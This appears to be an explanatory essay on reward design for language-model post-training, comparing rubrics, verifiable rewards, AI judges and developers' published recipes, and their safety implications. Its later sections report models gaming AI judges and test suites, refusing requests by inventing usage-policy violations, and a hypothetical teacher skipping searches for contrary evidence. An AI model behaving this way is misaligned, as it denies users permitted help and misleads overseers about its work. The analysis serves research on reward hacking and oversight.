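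*From Holistic Evaluation to Structured Criteria* treats rubrics as a distinct subject and defines them as explicit, structured, decomposable and verifiable. "Verifiable" here means that different evaluators can check each criterion separately and get the same result. The paper sorts rubrics by whether their criteria come from the task, the model's observed behaviour or outside knowledge such as professional standards. The four properties describe a rubric's form, so a rubric that only predicts people's preferences could have all of them, as could one based on a completed case record.

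*Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, a 2026 statistical review that shares its main title with the textbook, distinguishes rewards produced by checkers and other tools from rewards supplied by people or learned models. It describes the two as complementary, with different problems. Human feedback is noisy and varies from person to person, while verifiable rewards are often more accurate but may rarely be positive. Judged by these problems, most rubric rewards belong with human feedback, because even a poor answer usually earns some points and physicians often disagree about whether an answer meets a criterion.

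### Combining rubrics with checks

However they classify rubric rewards, developers increasingly combine them with checks by a program. The simplest way is to use each reward on different questions. *From Holistic Evaluation to Structured Criteria* describes a scientific reasoning project that scored closed questions against known answers and open questions with rubrics. Combining the two did better than using either alone.

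Yu and colleagues combine verifiable rewards and judged criteria within a single answer, and an answer that clearly fails an essential criterion gets no reward. They compared this with training on verifiable rewards alone, using three sets of training data and averaging the results over 15 tests. The original model scored 73.5. Verifiable rewards raised this to 76.4, 76.4 and 77.4, and the combined reward raised it to 77.7, 78.1 and 78.2. These gains are modest but consistent. The judged criteria may not account for all of the improvement, because the new system also rescaled and combined the scores differently.

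*Prompt-Level Reward Specifications for Open-Ended Post-Training* adds the parts one at a time. An AI judge scores each answer against the rubric and separately gives it an overall rating from 0 to 10. Programs check explicit requirements such as length and format. With the rubric score s_r, the overall rating s_g and the share of program checks passed s_c all on a scale from 0 to 1, the reward is

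reward = (s_r + s_c + α s_g) / (2 + α)

where α sets the influence of the overall rating and shrinks during training. These are the results for one seven-billion-parameter policy on two tests of following instructions and one of writing:

| Training reward | IFEval | IFBench | WritingBench | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None (original model) | 57.1 | 13.4 | 50.4 | 40.3 |
| Preference reward model | 56.1 | 17.9 | 58.7 | 44.2 |
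| Rubric | 64.7 | 18.9 | 57.9 | 47.2 |
| Rubric and overall rating | 65.7 | 19.3 | 58.4 | 47.8 |
| Rubric, overall rating and programs | 69.2 | 21.3 | 59.3 | 49.9 |

The programs helped most on the instruction tests, where requirements are often explicit, and added only 0.9 points in writing. No run used programs alone, because they cover too little of what makes an answer good. The rubric's advantage over the preference reward model, which did slightly better in writing, also came almost entirely from following instructions. This suggests that a rubric differs most from ordinary approval when the prompt contains definite requirements.

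Combining scores can improve a reward without adding a new kind of signal, so such gains don't show that rubrics and programs provide different kinds. Two opinions from the same judge can complement each other just as well. When the researchers used these scores to rank existing answers, the rubric alone scored 77.0, the overall rating alone 80.0, and the two together 84.7. Adding the programs raised this only to 85.1.

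Some checks exist mainly to make cheating harder. *Qwen-AgentWorld* (2026) trains a model to predict how a computer environment will respond to an agent's actions. An AI judge rates each prediction from 1 to 5 on five qualities, for a total of 5 to 25. For some of the data, a program also awards either 0 or 25. The developers weight the judge's score at 0.9 and the program's at 0.1, and call the program an "objective anchor" against reward hacking. Failing the program's check lowers the reward by 2.5 points, but a prediction can make that up by gaining three rating points from the judge, worth 0.9 each, so the check is a fairly weak safeguard. *From Holistic Evaluation to Structured Criteria* describes a stricter arrangement in StitchCUDA, a system for writing GPU code, where an answer that superficially satisfies the rubric earns no net reward unless the code works.

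### Seven reward designs compared

Asking a few separate questions about each reward brings out differences that a single label would conceal:

| Reward | Who set the standard? | Who applies it? | What do they inspect? | Can later events change the score? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| User rating | The user | The user | The reply, and perhaps its effects | Only if the user rates it after acting on it |
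| Preference reward model | Annotators, through earlier choices | A trained model | The reply | No |
| Written principles | The developer, in general terms | An AI judge | The reply | No |
| Rubric | An expert or a model, usually for one prompt | An AI judge | The reply | No |
| Rubric with reference | The rubric's author and the source of the reference | An AI judge | The reply and the reference | No, unless someone updates the reference |
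| Unit tests | A programmer or a model | A program | What the code does when it runs | Only through what happens in the test run |
| Measured real-world result | Whoever chose the measure | A person or instrument that records the result | The patient, some time later | Yes |

A separate category for rubrics is most useful for distinguishing who set the standard from who applied it. It helps a developer remember to check the rubric and the judge separately, and it gives a patient or a regulator something specific to dispute. Calling the score "approval" can obscure the distinction by suggesting that one evaluator holds and applies the standard.

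The category is much less useful for questions about consequences. An ordinary rubric has the same entries as a preference reward model in the last two columns, because in both cases a model scores the reply, and nothing that happens afterwards affects that score. The rubric's written form makes no difference to whether training can discover a treatment that experts undervalue.

How a developer classifies a reward seems to matter most on tasks where good answers can differ in many ways. *Where and What to Reward?* (2026) compares rule-based checks with a preference reward model, though not with rubrics. On maths prompts, switching from one to the other changed the results little. On open-ended tasks, the policy improved substantially only with the reward model, and it improved more when more of the training prompts were open-ended. The choice of prompts can also have a large effect on these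 tasks. With the same reward model, the policy scored 34.3 on one chat test after training on maths prompts and 61.2 after training on chat prompts.

A single category also groups very different rubrics together. Xu and colleagues use rubrics to predict preferences, whereas a rubric that contains the correct diagnosis from a patient's record is much closer to a verifiable reward. An AI judge applies both as lists of criteria, but a developer would have to correct wrong preference labels quite differently from a wrong diagnosis.

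Criteria within one rubric can differ just as much. *From Holistic Evaluation to Structured Criteria* describes research that compared shopping assistants' rubric scores with whether customers went on to buy. Criteria about the customer's trust predicted purchases, while those about technical ability did not, and averaging all the criteria weakened the prediction. The evaluators could agree closely on every criterion without noticing this, because the difference showed up only in the sales records.

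## Whether approval-based training has been displaced

Until about 2024, developers made chatbots helpful mainly by training them on people's preferences. DeepSeek-R1 then showed publicly that rewarding correct answers could by itself teach a model to reason, and verifiable rewards became the main focus. Lambert's *An introduction to reinforcement learning from human feedback and post-training* (2026) gives roughly this history, with verifiable rewards as the theme of 2025 and long tool-using tasks as the theme of 2026. He describes computing as "shifting more to RLVR" (reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards). Karpathy's description of these rewards as a major new stage of training fits this history, as does Silver and Sutton's call for grounded rewards.

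None of these writers claims that outcomes have displaced approval, and some of Lambert's figures are evidence against it. InstructGPT, the 2022 OpenAI model that set the standard recipe for training on human feedback, used about 100,000 preference comparisons. Tülu 3, from 2024, used about a million, along with only about 10,000 prompts that had verifiable rewards. Lambert, who worked on Tülu 3, trained it partly with direct preference optimization, which adjusts the policy to favour the preferred answer in each pair without a separate reward model. A developer can therefore train on a large amount of approval data without using reinforcement learning.

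Whether approval has been displaced also depends on what "displaced" means. Suppose doctors used to rate replies to the exhausted patient, and an AI judge with a rubric now does it. Approval has been displaced if that means people no longer rate each response, but not if it means an opinion no longer sets the reward. The claim can also mean that training no longer judges one action at a time. The switch to an AI judge doesn't settle that, because it depends on whether the policy answered the patient directly or spent an hour searching medical papers first.

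Even the first of these changes is less recent than it sounds, because preference reward models were already scoring outputs during training in 2022. AI judges have instead reduced the number of human comparisons that the score is based on.

### What developers have published

In 2026, five developers of open-weight models, which anyone can download, described their rewards: Moonshot in the *Kimi K2.5 Technical Report*, Z.ai in *GLM-5*, StepFun in *Step 3.5 Flash*, DeepSeek in *DeepSeek-V4*, and NVIDIA in *Nemotron 3.5 Super and Lightning*.

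| Report | Reward where answers can be checked | Reward for open-ended tasks | Source of the standard for open-ended tasks |
|---|---|---|---|
| *Kimi K2.5 Technical Report* | Rules that check the result | AI judges with several alternative rubrics | The company's "internal value criteria" |
| *GLM-5* | Right-or-wrong verdicts from judge models or other checkers | Rules, reward models and AI judges combined | Several sources, including answers written by human experts |
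| *Step 3.5 Flash* | Rules, and a model that checks science and maths answers | A judge that compares each answer with a fixed one; a rubric judge for research reports | Preference comparisons; rubrics for the reports |
| *DeepSeek-V4* | Rules and test cases | The policy itself, judging with rubrics | Rubrics and a small set of human annotations |
| *Nemotron 3.5 Super and Lightning* | Tests, exact matching and a model that checks answers | A judge that compares each answer with a fixed one and scores it by rubric | Newly collected preference data and rubrics |

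All five check answers against facts where possible and use a model's opinion where it isn't. Lambert says in *Lecture 5* that the clean distinction between human feedback and verifiable rewards is useful for teaching but rare in practice, because developers now mix rewards, rubrics and other tools.

DeepSeek comes closest to saying that approval-based training has been displaced. It has stopped using conventional preference reward models. For tasks that are hard to verify, the same network writes and evaluates the answers, and reinforcement learning improves it at both. DeepSeek says that this needs few human annotations and makes the scoring highly robust, because the judge can use the model's full reasoning ability. This greatly reduces human rating, but the reward is still a judge's opinion, and the judge is now the model itself. Liu and colleagues' policies also learned to fool judges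 that reasoned at length, so reasoning ability alone is weak support for the claim of robustness.

Moonshot now also uses AI judges' opinions to reward work that tests used to cover. Its coding and search agents earn rewards for verified results, and the judges add scores for qualities such as helpfulness, appropriate detail and the look of their output. Moonshot says rules have difficulty capturing these finer preferences. The company released a much larger successor, *Kimi K3* (2026), in July, and that model's rewards may differ.

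NVIDIA still trains on preferences but has repeatedly changed where that training fits in its pipeline. *Nemotron 3 Super* (2026) describes a main stage of training on verifiable rewards, then a stage for software engineering, then one for human feedback. By October, Nemotron 3.5 Super was training on verifiable rewards and human feedback together, with the matching verifier or reward model scoring each sample. NVIDIA then trained a separate "alignment teacher", mostly on human feedback, to improve the model's conversation. Its judge compares every answer with one from Gemma 4 31B, an open Google model, and scores each rubric criterion separately before averaging, instead of giving one overall mark.

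The names of these stages don't reliably indicate what they contain. *Nemotron 3 Ultra* (2026) describes a single stage of training with verifiable rewards that includes chat and safety as well as maths and code. Z.ai uses "outcome reward models" for general tasks such as writing and role-play, where "outcome" evidently means the finished answer rather than a fact about the world. Counting every stage with "verifiable" or "outcome" in its name as non-approval training would therefore exaggerate how much approval-based training has declined.

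Counting every use of an AI judge as approval-based training would overstate how much of that training remains. NVIDIA used a DeepSeek model to check maths and science answers, and StepFun found that such model-based checking improved results by an average of 2.0% over a standard maths-checking program. In these cases the model checks whether an answer is correct, and most such questions already have a settled answer. Its verdict is therefore much closer to an outcome signal than a judge's view of an essay is.

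Other developers' recipes are mixed too. According to Lambert, Alibaba trained the larger Qwen 3 models in stages much like DeepSeek-R1's. Ai2, a non-profit institute, trained Olmo 3 with both direct preference optimization and a long run of reinforcement learning. Both recipes date from 2025, and the field has changed quickly since.

### Counting again under each label

How far approval has declined at the five developers depends on how one classifies an AI judge's grade:

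| Developer | If the grade is approval | If it stands in for results | If it is a third kind of signal |
|---|---|---|---|
| Moonshot | Outcomes and approval | Outcomes only | Outcomes and judge grades |
| DeepSeek | Outcomes and approval | Outcomes only | Outcomes and judge grades |
| Z.ai | Outcomes and approval | Outcomes, perhaps with some approval | Outcomes and judge grades, perhaps with some approval |
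| StepFun | Outcomes and approval | Outcomes and approval | All three |
| NVIDIA | Outcomes and approval | Outcomes and approval | All three |

StepFun and NVIDIA still train partly on approval however an AI judge's grade is classified, because their main judges for open-ended tasks learned from preference comparisons. Whether Z.ai does too depends on whether its reward models learned the same way. If the grade counts as approval, all five developers still train on approval. If it counts as an outcome, two or perhaps three of them no longer do. If it is a third kind of signal, the same two or three have dropped approval, but in chat and writing they have replaced it with that signal rather than with outcomes.

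The case for displacement therefore rests mostly on Moonshot and DeepSeek. Moonshot's own description supports the approval label, because its judge scores answers by the company's values rather than by predicting an event that will later show whether the score was right. DeepSeek's case is less clear, because a rubric could contain established facts. Applying the stand-in label to either company would require evidence that higher grades lead to better results for users, and the trial in Nairobi showed that graded quality can improve without a clear improvement in health.

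Researchers who study AI judges also describe them as normal practice. Liu and colleagues wrote in March 2026 that human or AI feedback "remains the predominant training paradigm" where nobody can check an answer directly. *Rubric Dropout*, from August, calls grading by rubric "a standard way to post-train" models on such tasks. *What RL on Expert-Built Tasks Teaches Nemotron 3.5 Super* (November 2026) says reinforcement learning with "verifiable or rubric-graded rewards" is now a standard stage.

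These remarks come from the abstracts and introductions of papers and aren't based on a count. Liu and colleagues also use "judge" for preference reward models, so their remark shows that opinion still dominates such tasks, but not that rubrics have replaced learned preferences. The November remark doesn't separate rubrics from verifiable rewards. The five developers' reports are better evidence because they describe working systems, and in all five a model's opinion sets the reward for chat and writing. They are weaker evidence that judges with rubrics have become the standard source of that opinion, since StepFun still uses a preference-trained judge for most open-ended tasks and NVIDIA's judge combines preference training with rubrics.

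### What nobody outside the laboratories can count

A developer might use both kinds of reward but devote 95% of its computing to one of them. Lambert's statement that computing is shifting towards verifiable rewards is informed, since he has built such models, but he gives no percentage. He reports that reinforcement learning for Olmo 3.1, a later version of Ai2's model, took about 28 days on 224 processors, but that figure covers only one stage and isn't broken down by kind of reward.

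NVIDIA has published figures that come closer to a breakdown by type of reward. It trained several specialist models, which it calls teachers, and then combined their skills in a single model in two stages. The first stage ran for 30 steps of 512 prompts each and took 20% of the prompts from the material of the alignment teacher, which was trained mainly on human feedback. The second ran for 40 steps of 1,024 prompts each and took 30%. Over both stages, about 27% of the prompts went to the alignment teacher. About 64% went to teachers for reasoning, vision, and software and other agent tasks, whose rewards depended mostly on correct results. The rest went to a frozen copy of the model, which was used to keep the model from drifting.

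Measured by prompts, preference training is a substantial minority of the work. But the alignment teacher's share of the computing could be much smaller than its share of the prompts. NVIDIA allowed up to two hours for each attempt at a task when training its agentic teacher, while a chat reply may take only seconds.

OpenAI, Anthropic and Google make the strongest public models but don't publish how they divide computing among rewards. Anthropic used AI judges in Constitutional AI, and Liu and colleagues cite a 2024 project by OpenAI researchers that used reasoning models as judges in safety training. Neither project shows how much of a current model's training depends on such judges. The five open developers may not be representative, since four are Chinese companies and all five have reasons to choose cheap methods, reasons that closed laboratories may not share.

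Even if every laboratory fully described its training, it would be hard to tell which kind of reward mattered more when one answer earns both. Suppose a coding agent makes three attempts at a task and all three pass the tests, earning 1 point each. An AI judge then adds 0.09, 0.06 and 0.03 points for clarity. The tests supply about 94% of the total reward, but they don't distinguish between the attempts. GRPO would give the attempts advantages of 1.22, 0 and −1.22, so the judge's scores alone would determine what the policy learned.

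As a policy improves, it will produce more groups in which every attempt passes, and the judge's opinion will decide more of the updates even if the reward formula never changes. The size of those updates depends on the algorithm. Moonshot's algorithm subtracts the group's average reward but doesn't divide by the spread, so these three attempts would get only 0.03, 0 and −0.03. The judge would still decide the direction of the update, but it would be small. Outsiders can't tell how much of a model's behaviour came from opinion without the rewards for individual attempts, which developers rarely release.

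### Judging one action at a time

The switch from preference reward models to verifiable rewards changed who or what set the score, but it did not by itself lengthen the optimization horizon. Lambert compares the two methods and notes that both give one reward for a whole response. A policy that answers a maths problem in a single reply receives one score at the end, as does a chatbot trained on human feedback.

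When developers began training agents, the tasks came to involve longer sequences of actions. Z.ai built more than 10,000 environments where agents fix software, use a computer's command line or search through several sources, all with verifiable success. For Nemotron 3 Super, NVIDIA trained software engineering in a separate stage because each attempt took so much longer than an ordinary answer. For Nemotron 3.5 Super, it trained the agentic teacher only on complete tasks and excluded single-step exercises. On tasks like these, a reward at the end also reinforces everything the agent did earlier. The claim that training no longer judges one action at a time is therefore largely true of agents, whether the final reward comes from a test or an AI judge, but mostly not of chat.

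A newer method complicates this, because it scores every token separately. DeepSeek and NVIDIA train specialist models first and then combine them through on-policy distillation. Z.ai uses a similar method at the end of training, with earlier versions of the same model as teachers, to recover skills that the model lost between stages. The student, which is the model they will release, writes an answer, and training compares its choice of each token with what the relevant teacher would have chosen. In NVIDIA's version,

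advantage of a token = log P(token, according to the teacher) − log P(token, according to the student)

Suppose the student has written "I would recommend a" to the exhausted patient and continues with "blood". If the teacher gives that word a probability of 0.6 and the student gives it 0.3, the advantage is log 2, or about 0.69, and training makes the word more likely. If the teacher gives it only 0.1, the advantage is about −1.10. No judge reads the answer at this stage, and later words don't affect this word's score.

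This training is extremely short-sighted by MONA's standard, but it doesn't provide MONA's protection, because the teacher's probabilities come from its own earlier training, which may have rewarded whole tasks. If a teacher for research reports has learned to skip searches that might turn up contrary evidence, the student would receive positive advantages, token by token, for skipping them too. It would learn to do so without receiving a reward for the final report. DeepSeek used this method to replace an entire stage of mixed reinforcement learning and merged more than ten teachers, so the last major stage of training can look very different from the stages that shaped the behaviour.

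Behavior learned on short tasks can also carry over to longer ones. *What RL on Expert-Built Tasks Teaches Nemotron 3.5 Super* reports that a version of NVIDIA's model trained only on single requests with complicated constraints gained 8.3 points on a test of multi-turn conversation. The carryover was helpful here, but it means developers can't assume that what a model learns from single replies will affect only single replies.

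### What the label changes for safety

Some arguments for the safety of AI systems depend on the premise that approval limits what a model will pursue. If a policy earns rewards only for actions an overseer endorses, training gives it no reason to follow a plan the overseer would reject. Whether someone thinks this argument still applies to current models may depend on whether they classify rubric grades as approval or believe that outcomes have displaced approval.

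Both conclusions are premature, because the argument depends on particular features of approval, not on whether a reward is called approval. The overseer has to see the action, judge it before its results can justify it, and use a standard that the policy can't shift. A rubric grade on a single chat reply meets the first two conditions, at least for the visible text. A grade on a report that took a hundred searches meets neither for the searches, because the judge sees only what they led to.

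An AI judge's grade on a final answer can combine the main disadvantage of approval with the main danger of outcomes. The judge's understanding still limits what the policy can usefully learn, and the policy is also rewarded for earlier steps that an overseer would have stopped. Calling the grade "approval" therefore overstates how safe the training is, while calling it an "outcome" overstates how much the policy can discover.

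DeepSeek's model judges its own answers. This easily meets Christiano's condition that the overseer know at least as much as the agent, but it means the overseer is no longer independent of the agent. If training gives the model a mistaken belief about medicine, it may write the mistake and also approve of it. The rubrics and the small set of human annotations are the only outside checks, so the safety argument depends on them.

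A judge can also approve of answers that are very far from what its designers would endorse. Liu and colleagues trained models whose answers won high scores from several judges and followed a fixed routine. The models refused the request for breaking a usage policy, which they had made up to fit the request, and then added an assessment saying that the refusal was appropriate. No careful reader would have approved of this. Training showed that the limit on what the judge would accept was much looser than the safety argument needs.

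This is still a fairly mild failure, since the policy was useless rather than dangerous. *Rubric Dropout* describes another mild failure, in which a policy trained for a long time on fixed rubrics gradually lost variety and fell back on template-like answers. Both cases fit Christiano's expectation that poor approval would produce a lacklustre agent. However, both involved small models giving single replies, not capable agents working on long tasks.

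Christiano has become much more worried. At the Hinton Lectures in Toronto in November 2026, he said he saw "a high risk of an AI takeover within the next three years", as Forbes Australia reported. He is concerned that training rewards models for high scores instead of for helping people, and that models are learning to game the grading. This concern is compatible with his 2014 proposal, in which the agent acts on what its overseer would think after long consideration. A grade that an AI judge gives in a second is a much poorer target, and a policy can learn to raise it without becoming more like the agent he described.

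His warning also applies to rewards that involve no opinion, because a coding agent can game a test suite just as it can game a judge. How the grade is classified still affects what a developer should do about gaming. If the grade is approval, the priority is an overseer with more time, more independence and a view of the steps as well as the answer. If it stands in for results, the developer has to keep measuring those results throughout training, because a grade that predicted them at the start may stop doing so. If it is a third kind of signal, the rubric and the judge need separate checks, and even if both passed, the developer still wouldn't know what the policy does during steps that neither covers.
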